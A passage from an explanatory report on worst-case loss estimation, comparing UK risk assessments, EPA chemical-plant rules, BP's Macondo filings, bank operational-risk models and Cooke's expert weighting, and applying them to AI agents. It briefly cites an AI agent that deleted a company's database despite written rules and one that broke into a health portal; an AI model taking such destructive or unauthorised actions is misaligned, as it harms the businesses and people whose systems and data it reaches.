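The company can ask a more precise question than the government does. It could ask for the loss that has a 1 in 200 chance of being exceeded in the next year, rather than the worst plausible loss. It should also ask for one figure that assumes the safeguards work and another that assumes they fail. Asking for both figures would have exposed the mismatch between the influenza and SARS scenarios.

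Hammond's objection is much weaker for a company, because three scenarios for each of four agents makes only 12. The scenarios should include combinations of bad conditions. Suppose the retailer's agent pays 2,000 false refunds of $500 each over a weekend, which loses $1 million. In a separate scenario, the $500 limit fails and the agent makes 20 payments of $50,000, which also loses $1 million. If the limit fails and nobody notices all weekend, the agent could make 2,000 payments of $50,000, which would lose $100 million. The money in the account might cap the loss well below that, but then the managers need to check the account balance.

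Other parts of the procedure transfer less well. Officials can draw on long records of floods and storms and on hundreds of experts, whereas a company may have used its agent for only a few months. The company cannot reliably tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance, so a very low inclusion threshold would give a false impression of precision. Periods of two or five years are also too long for an agent whose model or permissions may change next month. The government now updates its assessment several times a year, and the academy recommends timing reviews according to how quickly a risk changes. For an agent, that means reviewing the worst case whenever the agent gains access to another system.

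The government also has reason to leave out extreme scenarios, because it wants plans that are proportionate and work for many kinds of emergency. An insurer or regulator may not share this aim. A regulator may care most about the extremes, because they could bankrupt the company and leave its clients with the rest of the loss.

Expert review is worth copying, but it is not enough on its own. Officials already had expert review groups in 2019, including one on human welfare, and the gap between 200 and 820,000 deaths remained. Reviewers who receive a finished scenario tend to discuss whether its details are right, so the company should give reviewers a list of everything the agent can reach and ask them to write their own worst case before they see the owner's.

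## Worst-case rules for chemical plants and offshore oil wells

UK officials could make different assumptions about safeguards in each worst case, and they made opposite ones for influenza and SARS. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives chemical plants much less choice. Under its Risk Management Program, issued in 1996, the agency tells every plant what to assume has gone wrong and asks for facts about the plant's site. Offshore oil companies have more freedom, because they estimate a "worst case discharge" for each of their wells. BP had filed a very large estimate for the well beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, but was still unprepared when the well blew out in 2010.

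### What a chemical plant has to assume

The program covers sites that hold more than a set quantity of certain toxic or flammable substances, such as chlorine, ammonia and propane. In its guidance for operators, EPA (1999) defines the worst case as the release of the largest quantity from a single vessel or pipe that gives the greatest distance to an "endpoint", where the gas, heat or blast is too weak for a short exposure to cause serious injuries. Operators report that distance and the number of people who live within it.

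They must also file at least one milder "alternative" scenario. The table compares the two scenarios for a toxic gas. It uses the current text of the rule, *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

| | Worst case | Alternative scenario |
|---|---|---|
| What escapes | Everything in the largest vessel or pipe | The operator's choice, such as a leak from a split hose |
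| How fast | All of it within 10 minutes | Depends on the accident |
| Weather | A light wind of 1.5 meters per second and very stable air, so the gas disperses slowly | Typical for the site |
| Safeguards that count | Passive only | Passive and active |
| Likelihood | Ignored | Higher than that of the worst case |

A passive safeguard works without any human, mechanical or other energy input. A wall around a tank is passive, while an alarm or an automatic shutoff valve is active. Even a passive safeguard counts only if it would survive the accident and still work.

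Suppose a plant's largest tank holds 20,000 pounds of chlorine. The worst case must assume that all of it escapes, even if a manager expects, perhaps correctly, that the shutoff valve would limit the loss to one minute's worth, or 2,000 pounds. The operator spreads the 20,000 pounds over 10 minutes to get a release rate of 2,000 pounds a minute, then uses EPA's tables or a computer model to find how far the gas could cause harm. The operator can take the valve into account in the alternative scenario, where a split hose might leak 200 pounds a minute for five minutes, or 1,000 pounds in all.

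For toxic liquids, the operator assumes that the whole tank spills and spreads into a pool 1 centimeter deep. Ten cubic meters would cover 1,000 square meters. A wall that confined the spill to 100 square meters would cut the evaporation rate to about a tenth, and the operator could use the lower rate because the wall works without anyone present.

Plants have a motive to report that a worst-case release would travel only a short distance. A process qualifies for the lightest requirements if that release would reach no homes, schools or other public places and the process has had no recent accident that caused harm outside the site. Under a looser rule, a manager could shorten the distance by assuming a quick response or a helpful wind, whether out of wishful thinking or to save money. EPA's fixed assumptions prevent most of this. They also make the filing easier to check, because an inspector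 can compare the reported quantity with the size of the tank.

The rules still leave operators some room to make optimistic estimates. Operators can take into account written procedures that limit how much a tank holds. A procedure that kept the chlorine tank half full would halve the release rate, but only if staff had followed it on the day of the accident. PocketOS's written rules for its agent were a similar safeguard, but the agent deleted the database anyway. Operators can also choose which model to use, and EPA warns that results sometimes vary considerably between models. One common program reports nothing beyond 6 miles, while EPA's tables go up to 25 miles.

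### An unrealistic figure without a probability

The main objection to the worst case is that it is unrealistic. EPA concedes that the required weather is rare and unlikely to last long, and that the method will usually overestimate the distance. It "strongly urges" communities and industry not to rely on worst-case distances in emergency planning, and recommends the alternative scenarios as a more reasonable basis. EPA still considers the worst-case distances useful for comparing sites, because every plant uses the same assumptions. A town with two plants can see which one deserves attention first, even if both distances are too long.

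Operators also do not have to consider what might cause the worst-case release or how likely it is, so an insurer could not set a premium from the filing. People can make the danger sound more immediate than the filings justify. In a comment to EPA, Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law group, and its allies wrote that over 177 million Americans live in a "worst-case scenario zone". That figure does not show how many of them are likely to be harmed. Operators count everyone in a circle around the plant, but a gas cloud drifts downwind, so one release would usually reach only part of the circle.

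EPA's *Air dispersion models and accounting for multiple vessels* confirms that operators calculating their worst case need not consider how releases from several vessels could compound one another. An explosion that ruptured three tanks could therefore exceed the official worst case. The omission resembles the one at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, where one fire disabled five cooling systems. A newer EPA rule on spills into water also starts from the largest single container, but its text in the eCFR has a separate provision for interconnected containers. EPA has delayed the compliance date for that rule, according to GAO's *Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plans*.

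### The rule in 2026 and who can see the scenarios

The section that defines the worst case has not changed since 1999, although EPA has revised other parts of the program several times. In 2024 it added requirements such as outside audits and studies of safer technology, most of which plants must meet by May 2027. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), published in February, proposed to withdraw or weaken many of these additions, but its list of changes does not include the worst-case analysis. In its August summary, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year. EPA does not appear to have issued one by early December.

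The public can see the scenarios only under tight restrictions. Under eCFR's *Public Access*, anyone can read paper copies in at least 50 reading rooms across the country, but cannot photocopy them. Visitors who show photo identification can see the scenarios for up to ten sites a month, regardless of location, as well as those for sites that could affect the area where they live or work. Online, people can check whether an address might be in a danger zone. The online database can include the assumed wind speed, the duration of the release and the safeguards counted, but not the distance or the number of people within it.

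The restrictions exist because the scenarios could help terrorists choose a target. In 2019 EPA argued that even public facts become more useful to an attacker when collected in one place. In 2024 it cited two studies that found releasing such information had not contributed to crimes, and it released an online tool with most of the program's other data. EDGI (2026), a group that tracks federal environmental data, complained that the tool's removal in April 2025 made it harder for the public to comment on the new proposal. EPA now proposes to provide the data through a version of the tool without a map.

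Publishing a company's worst-case estimate for an AI agent raises the same problem, because a full list of what each credential can access would help attackers. The company could give the full estimate to its regulator or insurer and publish only the assumptions. Outsiders could then judge whether the assumptions were severe enough, but they would have to trust the regulator or insurer to check the rest.

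### What BP filed

Offshore operators use what they know about the reservoir to estimate how much oil could escape from an uncontrolled well. BP gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day in the exploration plan it filed in early 2009 for its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The well blew out on April 20, 2010, and oil flowed for 87 days.

| Estimate | Barrels a day |
|---|---|
| BP's worst case, early 2009 | 162,000 |
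| First official estimate of the leak, April 2010 | 1,000 |
| Official estimate from late April | 5,000 |
| Final official estimate for the start of the spill | 62,000 |
| Final official estimate for the end of the spill | 53,000 |

BP's worst case was 2.6 times the highest official estimate of the actual flow. At BP's worst-case rate, the well would have released 4.86 million barrels in 30 days, about as much as it actually released in 87 days. The Los Angeles Times article *BP wins OK for exploration plan in Gulf of Mexico* (2011) puts the total at nearly 5 million barrels and the number of workers killed at 11. A court later calculated that just over 3 million barrels had spilled, which makes BP's worst case look even more cautious.

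The early official estimates of the spill rate were far too low, although a figure 32 times the second estimate was already on file. The Natchez Democrat's *Document*, a report from the first weeks of the spill, describes a news conference at which someone asked about outside estimates five times the official rate. Coast Guard Admiral Mary Landry advised against getting "fixated on an estimate" and said responders had worked back from a worst-case scenario since the first day. BP's Doug Suttles said the flow was impossible to measure.

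### Why the large number did not help

Before the blowout, BP had told regulators that it could recover about 490,000 barrels a day, three times its worst case for Macondo. The figure came from a federal formula that counted 20 percent of the liquid each skimmer, a machine that collects oil from the water's surface, could pump in 24 hours. A skimmer that could pump 1,000 barrels an hour counted as 4,800 barrels a day. The 20 percent allowed for darkness, rough seas and thick oil, but the formula assumed that each skimmer would have enough oil within reach.

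In August 2010, the government estimated that skimming had recovered about 3 percent of the oil. That is roughly 150,000 barrels over the whole spill, or 1,700 a day, and less than a third of the 490,000 barrels BP had said it could recover in a single day. The comparison is somewhat unfair because crews burned some of the oil, captured some at the well and broke up some with chemicals, and some never reached the surface. But even a company with much better luck would have fallen far short of the daily rate BP claimed.

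This formula was also a prescribed assumption, and it was optimistic. Prescribing assumptions prevents companies from choosing convenient ones, but the regulator still has to choose severe ones. Otherwise, every company that uses its assumptions will be overconfident in the same way.

The rest of BP's paperwork suggests that nobody had thought hard about a blowout. In its exploration plan, BP called a spill unlikely and expected no significant harm, citing the well's distance from shore (48 miles) and its own ability to respond. The plan had no blowout scenario because the regulator did not require one for that well. BP's response plan for the Gulf listed walruses among the wildlife to protect, though none live there. At least three other oil companies had walruses in their Gulf plans, so the companies had probably all reused text written for a colder region.

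Most importantly, BP had no device ready to cap a well about 1,500 meters under water, so engineers had to develop and try several during the spill. A worst-case estimate of 162,000 barrels a day should have prompted someone to ask how BP would stop the flow, but BP could file the estimate without a convincing answer.

Regulators have since asked for more detail. According to slides from the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), an exploration plan must include a blowout scenario. Besides the daily flow rate, operators now have to estimate how long the oil could flow and how long a relief well would take to drill. They also revise their figures on request. In February 2026, BP added a requested worst-case table to its *Supplemental Development Operations Coordination Document* (2026) for another Gulf well.

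The operators' estimates are still hard to compare. Hart Energy's *LLOG Eyes Macondo Block Well* reports that another company, LLOG, later planned a well in the same block as Macondo. LLOG's worst case was 2.23 million barrels over 109 days, an average of about 20,500 a day. Macondo had averaged more than 34,000 a day by the court's calculation. LLOG may have had good geological or engineering reasons for a worst case milder than the earlier accident there, but a reader can't tell from the totals. Chemical plants' filings are easier to compare because they use largely the same assumptions about weather, timing and safeguards.

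### Fixed assumptions for AI agents

A regulator or insurer could apply EPA's approach to AI agents by setting the failure assumptions itself and asking each company for facts about its systems. It might tell companies to assume that the agent misuses every credential it can find, that human approval and monitoring fail, and that nobody notices for three days. A safeguard would count only if it worked without anyone's attention and the agent couldn't change it. A backup the agent can't reach would count, but a written instruction to the agent would not. The company would supply its account balances, the number of records it holds and the age of its backups.

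Suppose the payroll company holds $400 million of its clients' money, and its bank blocks all transfers above $50 million a day. The agent could send out $150 million over three days, which is the company's worst case for this pathway. If the only limit were an employee's approval, the worst case would be the full $400 million. The company does not have to judge how careful the employee is, and it can see that the bank's limit reduces the worst case by $250 million.

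Facts about an agent are harder to collect than the size of a tank. PocketOS would have filed the wrong answer if it had listed its token as one for changing web domains, because the token could do anything in the account. A rule could require a company to assume that a credential has such broad access unless the company has tested the credential's limits. EPA's rule in the eCFR treats weather in a similar way. A plant must assume a wind of 1.5 meters per second and very stable air unless three years of local records show that the wind was always stronger or the air always less stable.

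The method works less well when the harm falls on other people's systems, because the company has no figure like a tank's size to report. For an agent like the one that broke into the Australian health portal, a regulator might tell the company to assume a breach of one outside site that holds sensitive records. Choosing one site rather than ten would be somewhat arbitrary, and a poor choice would affect every company's estimate, though the regulator could correct it for all of them at once.

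Neither US rule provides evidence that fixed assumptions make estimates more accurate. EPA notes that there is almost no data from experiments or accidents to check its longest distances. The stronger argument for fixed assumptions is that they limit the choices a hopeful or dishonest manager can make, and that outsiders can see which choices remain.

BP's experience suggests that a regulator should ask for a demonstration along with the worst-case estimate. The payroll company could run a drill, starting on a holiday weekend when few staff are at work, in which it revokes the agent's credentials and times how long payments take to stop. If that took five days, the three-day assumption would be too short for this company, and its worst case should rise from $150 million to $250 million.

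## Banks estimating their own once-in-a-thousand-years loss

The EPA fixes most of the assumptions in a chemical plant's worst case because a plant can gain from reporting a mild one. In the 2000s, bank supervisors gave large banks much more freedom in estimating extreme losses from fraud, system failures and lawsuits. The banks could use their own models, even though a lower estimate let them hold less capital.

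Capital is money from a bank's owners that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from many countries, agrees on minimum amounts of capital, which national regulators write into their own rules. Its second set of standards, Basel II, added a requirement to hold capital against operational risk, the risk of loss from failures of processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Operational risk includes legal costs but not damage to reputation. It would include losses from a bank's AI agent paying the wrong people.

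*Bank Capital for Operational Risk* (Ames, Schuermann and Scott, 2014) describes the three ways Basel II offered to set this capital. A bank could hold 15 percent of its average annual gross income, apply a different percentage to each line of business, or build its own model under the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA). US regulators required the AMA for large banks. The model had to estimate the 99.9th percentile of losses over one year, which is the once-in-1,000-years loss, although many banks had no more than 10 or 15 years of data.

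### Too few large losses

Long records would not have helped much, because most of the losses in them were small. The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) covers 10.6 million losses at 119 banks, worth €59.6 billion. The 20 largest losses made up almost 30 percent of that sum. At the typical bank, more than 90 percent of losses were below €20,000, and the median bank had no loss of €10 million or more.

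Banks therefore also had to use other banks' losses, indicators of how good their own controls were, and scenarios, in which staff estimated possible severe losses. The largest data-sharing group removed names and descriptions to protect its members, so a bank often could not tell whether a huge loss elsewhere was relevant to it. Ames and colleagues point out that other banks' penalties for rigging LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, could raise the capital required of banks that had no part in setting it.

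Scenarios filled most of the gap. At the median bank, they supplied 94 percent of the data points above €10 million. The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009) reports on 42 banks that used the AMA or were serious candidates for it. Among the banks that put scenarios directly into the calculation, scenarios contributed a median of 55 percent of the capital figure. The median was 84 percent in Japan and 33 percent in North America.

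### Inside a scenario workshop

Ninety percent of the 42 banks collected scenarios in workshops. *Biases in scenario analyses and how to mitigate them* describes a workshop where more than ten senior staff from different departments assessed a single scenario. Participants typically look at past losses at their own bank and elsewhere, consider which controls would limit the damage, and estimate how often the event would happen and how much it would cost.

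The 65 banks that gave the Committee their scenarios asked for these estimates in three ways. Thirty-four asked for one loss and its frequency, 18 asked for percentiles, such as the loss that one event in ten would exceed, and 13 named several ranges of loss and asked how often each would occur. The third way is closest to the format that produced the smallest errors in the experiment by Seaver and colleagues, but the fewest banks used it. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (2013) describes published studies of expert elicitation in this field as scarce, so banks had little research to guide them.

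Suppose a bank's scenario is a faulty software update that sends thousands of payments twice. Staff expect this to happen once every ten years. They put the median loss at €10 million and think one event in ten would cost more than €50 million.

*Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2016) sets out the calculation that most AMA banks used. The model adds up all losses in a year, and the capital is the amount that this total has a 0.1 percent chance of exceeding. If a type of event happens once in ten years, the capital is roughly the loss that one such event in a hundred exceeds, because 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000. This ignores the rare years with two such events.

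The bank's analysts calculate the one-in-a-hundred loss by fitting a curve to the two amounts that staff estimated in the workshop, the median loss and the one-in-ten loss. A common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. On a bell curve, the 90th percentile is 1.2816 standard deviations above the median and the 99th is 2.326. The one-in-ten loss is 5 times the median of €10 million, so the one-in-a-hundred loss is €10 million × 5^(2.326/1.2816), or about €186 million.

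The table shows how the capital changes if staff give a slightly different one-in-ten loss or the analysts choose another curve. The Weibull has a thinner tail than the lognormal, and the power law has a fatter one.

| Loss that one event in ten exceeds | Capital with a Weibull curve | Capital with a lognormal curve | Capital with a power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 million | €89 million | €124 million | €291 million |
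| €50 million | €127 million | €186 million | €500 million |
| €60 million | €169 million | €259 million | €779 million |

If staff lower their estimate by 20 percent, from €50 million to €40 million, the lognormal capital falls by a third. Changing the curve has an even larger effect, although all the curves in a given row fit the staff's answers perfectly. The banks in the Committee's survey used lognormal and Weibull curves, and many used a third type that can have a power-law tail. Frequency matters less here, since halving it from once in 10 years to once in 20 would lower the lognormal capital from €186 million to €132 million.

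Real loss records were not always enough to determine the estimate either. Ames and colleagues describe an American bank whose data fitted a range of lognormal curves almost equally well. Depending on the curve, the bank needed $500 million, $1 billion or $5 billion in capital.

A bank also has to combine its scenarios, and the median bank used 115 of them. Adding up the capital for each type of risk would mean assuming that all the extreme losses happen in the same year. The median AMA bank that reported an adjustment assumed that they usually would not, which cut its total by 22 percent. The Basel Committee warned that the most popular method for making this adjustment might underestimate the chance of several extreme losses at once.

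### Anchoring and disagreement

The workshops were conducive to anchoring. Ninety percent of the 42 banks used their own past losses as an input, but only 26 percent explicitly addressed anchoring, and 40 percent addressed overconfidence. The Committee noted that anchoring tends to make estimates of extreme values, such as the 99.9th percentile, too low, but it did not measure the size of this effect.

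The data are mixed. Among losses above €1 million, the lower and middle percentiles of the scenarios closely matched those of actual losses, which could reflect either anchoring or sensible use of the records. But staff were willing to imagine much larger losses than they had seen. At the typical bank, the scenarios implied a once-in-1,000-years loss about 27 times the largest on record.

But the estimates grew surprisingly slowly as the events became rarer. The typical once-in-1,000-years loss was €194 million, only 2.2 times the typical once-in-100-years loss of €88 million. Under the power law that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted to IT cost overruns, a loss ten times as rare would be almost six times as large. Bank losses may have a thinner tail than IT cost overruns. The most common question format could also have lowered the once-in-1,000-years estimate, because a list of single losses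 cannot produce an estimate larger than the largest loss on it.

A quarter of the banks put their largest scenario below €25 million, and another quarter put theirs above €318 million. Estimates for unauthorized trading ranged from €1 million to €1.2 billion. Much of this variation must reflect the banks' different sizes and businesses, so it does not prove that similar banks gave different answers. But their methods certainly differed. *AMA diversity surprises experts*, a trade report on an earlier Committee survey, described a near total lack of consensus.

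There is a cleaner test for market risk, the risk of losses from price changes. Ames and colleagues report that the Committee asked 15 banks to calculate capital for the same hypothetical portfolios, and that the highest answers were two to three times the lowest. Operational risk is harder to measure, so banks with identical operational risks would probably have disagreed at least as much.

### When a low answer pays

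At the invented bank, lowering the one-in-ten loss from €50 million to €40 million reduces the required capital by €62 million. If capital costs the bank 8 percent a year more than borrowed money, the lower estimate saves about €5 million a year. It is also very hard to disprove, because even if €50 million was the right figure, a loss that large would occur only once a century.

The saving could encourage wishful thinking as well as deliberate understatement. The Actuary Magazine's *Calculated Risk* adds that experts may be uncomfortable answering questions about their own potential losses or errors. Only a third of the banks in the survey explicitly addressed motives of this kind. Most had risk staff and auditors review the scenarios, but in-house reviewers work for the bank that benefits from a low figure. Supervisors also noticed that some banks capped the size of the losses they entered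 into their models.

The typical AMA bank held operational risk capital equal to 10.8 percent of gross income, compared with 12.8 percent at other banks, even though AMA banks had two to three times as many losses of €1 million or more for their size. Banks shading their estimates downward would produce this pattern, but there are other explanations. The Basel Committee suggested that AMA banks were larger and more complex and kept better records of their losses. Banks may also have been more eager to adopt the AMA if they expected it to lower their capital.

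US supervisors responded by distrusting scenarios. According to Ames and colleagues, the industry widely believed that US regulators would let scenarios raise a bank's capital but never lower it. Such a policy removes the reward for a low estimate, but it penalizes candor, because a team that thinks of a new way to lose €500 million makes its bank hold more capital. Ames and colleagues object that it also gives banks no credit for improving their controls. Two of them worked for a consulting firm with bank clients and a bank supported the third's work, so they are not neutral. Their objection is still serious for anyone planning to base an AI agent's insurance premium on its owner's worst-case estimate.

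### Why the Committee abandoned the banks' models

The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed abolishing the AMA. It argued that the AMA's complexity and the variety of banks' models had made capital figures hard to compare and eroded confidence in them. The Committee agreed to the change in December 2017.

The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) gives further reasons. When banks' own models set their minimum capital, the banks had an incentive to make their assets look safer, across all types of risk. Capital requirements for operational risk had not covered some banks' losses in the financial crisis, and the sources of those losses, such as fines for misconduct, were hard to predict with internal models. Ames and colleagues put financial institutions' fines and penalties at $31.3 billion in 2012 and $43.4 billion in 2013. To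 foresee such fines, people in a workshop would have had to suggest that their own colleagues were breaking the rules.

The replacement is a single formula. It multiplies a measure based on the bank's income, which rises with size, by a factor that reflects the bank's own losses over ten years. The bank can no longer lower its requirement by choosing a mild scenario or a thin-tailed curve. But the formula does not account for a danger that has not yet caused a loss, such as a newly installed AI agent with access to the payment system.

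Peters and colleagues wanted to keep the AMA and standardize it. They tested the formula proposed in 2016 on simulated banks whose income and risks never changed, and found that chance losses alone could more than double required capital from one year to the next. Two banks with the same risks could therefore still get very different capital requirements. National rules also vary, and Grant Thornton's *The tower of Basel III* describes adoption of the wider reforms in the EU, the UK and the US as fragmented.

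### What the workshops were good for

Defenders of the workshops argue that the capital figure was never their main benefit. Ames and colleagues, who are skeptical of the models, write that experts who discuss a scenario often find new ways to control the risk, much as they would after a real loss. Kelliher and fellow actuaries, writing about operational risk models, suggest that a firm may gain more from using scenarios in everyday risk management than from the resulting capital figures. Panelists at an industry conference covered in *Scenarios fill the speculative gaps, op risk panel says* argued that a model without scenarios could miss some events. These are the judgments of practitioners, many of whom work with scenarios for a living, but they fit the experience of PocketOS, where discussing the agent's token would have been useful even without a figure for the loss.

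Banks have continued to use scenarios since the reforms, including in their internal assessments of how much capital they need, according to *Operational Risk Scenario Analysis* (Leung, 2026), a guide for bank risk staff. The scenarios must be "severe but plausible" and use external data, and banks must document that the scenarios have been challenged. Supervisors' stress tests, which assess how a bank would cope with a severe recession, also cover operational losses. In the US tests that Ames and colleagues describe, banks had to model how these losses would change with unemployment or stock market volatility.

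Ames and colleagues also proposed a compromise that could work for AI agents. A bank would estimate a less extreme percentile of its yearly loss, such as the 95th, and the regulator would set a multiplier to scale that estimate up to the 99.9th. In the double-payment example, the 95th percentile is about €10 million, close to the median loss that staff estimated directly. The regulator would take over choosing the curve, which affects the capital in the table more than the staff's answers do.

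Companies would still gain from reporting a low estimate, but a regulator could catch them sooner. If 100 companies each report the 95th percentile of annual losses from their agents, about five should exceed their figure in a year. If 20 do, the estimates are probably too low. The regulator would need several multipliers, because a single one would be too harsh for an agent whose payments the bank's systems strictly limit and too lenient for one that can reach every account.

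## Cooke's method for weighting experts

The senior staff in the banks' workshops had rank and experience, but neither shows that someone estimates well. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) notes that age, experience and colleagues' recommendations rarely identify the person who will do best. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing experts instead. They answer questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know, and those who do well get more weight. Cooke called this the classical model because it resembles classical hypothesis testing.

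Analysts have applied Cooke's method to nuclear safety, food-borne disease and aviation. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes it as a key aid to decisions during the eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat from 1995 to 2018. Researchers have tested the method many times, but mostly on the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles, and a worst case usually lies above that range.

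### Scoring two experts

Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every question. The target questions are the ones the organization needs answered, such as how much a leak of payroll records would cost. The calibration questions have the same format, but the analyst can check the answers.

The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert's percentiles are right, 5 percent of true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45 percent between the 5th and the 50th, 45 percent between the 50th and the 95th, and 5 percent above the 95th. Statistical accuracy measures how well the results fit this pattern. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the formula. With N calibration questions, expected shares p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) and actual shares s, the analyst calculates

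D = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)].

An empty interval adds nothing to D. D is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. For an expert whose percentiles are right, D roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for how far counts differ from their expected values by chance. Statistical accuracy is the p-value, the probability that such an expert would get a D at least as large as the one observed. Scores range from 0 (bad) to 1 (good).

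Suppose two experts answer ten calibration questions.

| | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | D | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected count | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 15.7 | 0.001 |

Two of the ten true values fell outside Expert A's 90 percent ranges, and six fell outside Expert B's. For Expert A, D = 20 × [0.2 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 ln(0.4/0.45)] = 0.89, which gives a score of 0.83. This is the highest possible score with ten questions, because a perfect score would require a fractional number of true values in each interval.

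The gap between scores of 0.83 and 0.001 is meaningful, but smaller gaps often are not. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, compare two experts who gave identical 5th and 95th percentiles. One scored 0.83 and the other 0.39, only because four of the second expert's medians exactly matched the true answers, which were therefore counted in the interval below the median. The chi-squared approximation used to calculate the scores is also poor with only ten questions.

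A test of ten questions can also fail to detect serious overconfidence. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) considers an expert whose 90 percent ranges contain the truth only 60 percent of the time. On ten questions, this expert has a 54 percent chance of scoring below 0.05 and a 14 percent chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated colleague.

An expert could score well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so the method has a second score, for information. It compares the four intervals with a background range, which the analyst makes wide enough to hold every expert's answers. If rᵢ is the share of that range that interval i takes up, the score for one question is

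p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄),

and the analyst averages it over the questions. Hanea and Nane give examples with percentages, where the background range is 0 to 100. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. One who answers 40, 50 and 60, a range half as wide, scores about 1.1. (When answers differ by factors of thousands, analysts usually measure the range on a logarithmic scale.)

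An expert's weight is then

w = accuracy × information if accuracy is at least α, and 0 otherwise.

The analyst tries different values of the cutoff α and keeps the one whose weighted combination scores best on the calibration questions. Suppose Expert A's information score is 0.55 and Expert B's is 1.1. Multiplying these by their accuracy scores gives 0.83 × 0.55 = 0.46 for A and 0.0013 × 1.1 = 0.0014 for B, so B would get only 0.3 percent of the weight even without a cutoff. Accuracy affects the weights more than information does because accuracy scores can differ by factors of thousands within a panel, while information scores seldom differ by more than a small factor.

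Finally, the analyst multiplies each expert's probability distribution by that expert's share of the weight and adds up the results. In a common variant called "item weights", the analyst recalculates the information score for each question, so an expert who gives a narrower range on one question gets more weight there.

### Why averaging percentiles hides extremes

A simpler way to combine experts' estimates is to average their percentiles, but this can hide a serious warning. Suppose one expert is 90 percent sure that an incident would cost £1 million to £2 million, and another is 90 percent sure that it would cost £10 million to £20 million. Both are thinking of lognormal distributions. Averaging gives a 5th percentile of £5.5 million and a 95th of £11 million. Neither expert believes this, because the first thinks a loss above £5.5 million is practically impossible and the second thinks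 the loss will probably exceed £11 million.

Pooling averages the probabilities instead. The first expert gives almost no chance of a loss above £10 million, so the pooled chance of exceeding any larger amount is half the second expert's. The pooled 95th percentile is therefore the second expert's 90th percentile. That expert's median is £14.14 million, and the standard deviation of the logarithm of the loss is 0.2107, so the 90th percentile is £14.14 million × e^(1.2816 × 0.2107), or about £18.5 million. The pooled chance of a loss above £11 million is 44 percent, compared with 5 percent under the earlier averaging.

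The difference can be even greater in a larger panel with one dissenter.

| Panel | 95th percentile by averaging | 95th percentile by pooling | 99th percentile by pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert at £1–2 million, one at £10–20 million | £11 million | £18.5 million | £21.8 million |
| Nine at £1–2 million, one at £10–20 million | £3.8 million | £14.1 million | £18.5 million |
| Nineteen at £1–2 million, one at £10–20 million | £2.9 million | £4.7 million | £16.9 million |

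When twenty experts are weighted equally, a lone dissenter barely changes the pooled 95th percentile but can noticeably change the 99th. An organization should look at the individual answers as well as the combined figure, because the dissenter may be the only one who knows what a certain credential allows.

Averaging percentiles shows the same weakness on real panels. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 and scored each combined estimate as if it came from a single expert. Averaged percentiles had a statistical accuracy below 0.05 in 18 studies, compared with one study for equally weighted pooling.

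Averaging can also distort the middle estimate. Cooke and colleagues describe a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of the pooled distribution was close to the true number, 200.

Averaging still has defenders, partly because it needs no assumption about the shape of each expert's distribution. Hemming and colleagues also note that it generally does better than relying on the most highly regarded expert. But averaging removes the disagreement between experts, which is often the most important thing they have to report about a worst case.

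### Two panels on melting ice sheets

In a 2013 study, Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall used the classical model to estimate how much melting ice sheets would add to sea levels. Nobody could check the ten experts' estimates in time, so the experts also answered 11 calibration questions. The table gives the scores that Colson and Cooke report.

| Estimate | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product |
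|---|---|---|---|
| All ten experts, equal weights | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Performance weights, set question by question | 0.62 | 1.04 | 0.64 |
| Best single expert | 0.40 | 1.55 | 0.62 |

Performance weighting doubled the information and slightly improved accuracy here, but the analysts had chosen the weights to do well on these same 11 questions. When Colson and Cooke set one fixed weight per expert using about four-fifths of the questions and tested the weights on the rest, the weighted estimate scored 12 percent below the equally weighted one.

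Only two of the ten experts received any weight in the question-by-question version. The other eight still affected the result, because every expert's answers help set the background range. Hanea and Nane found that removing one of the zero-weight experts altogether lowered the combination's accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3.

A larger ice-sheet panel in 2018 had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, and its weights were very unstable. Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights for all 560 ways of choosing 13 of the 16 questions. Eight experts got some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. Leaving out three questions could therefore be enough to change which expert held all the weight. A board would find it hard to defend a worst case that depended on one expert chosen this way.

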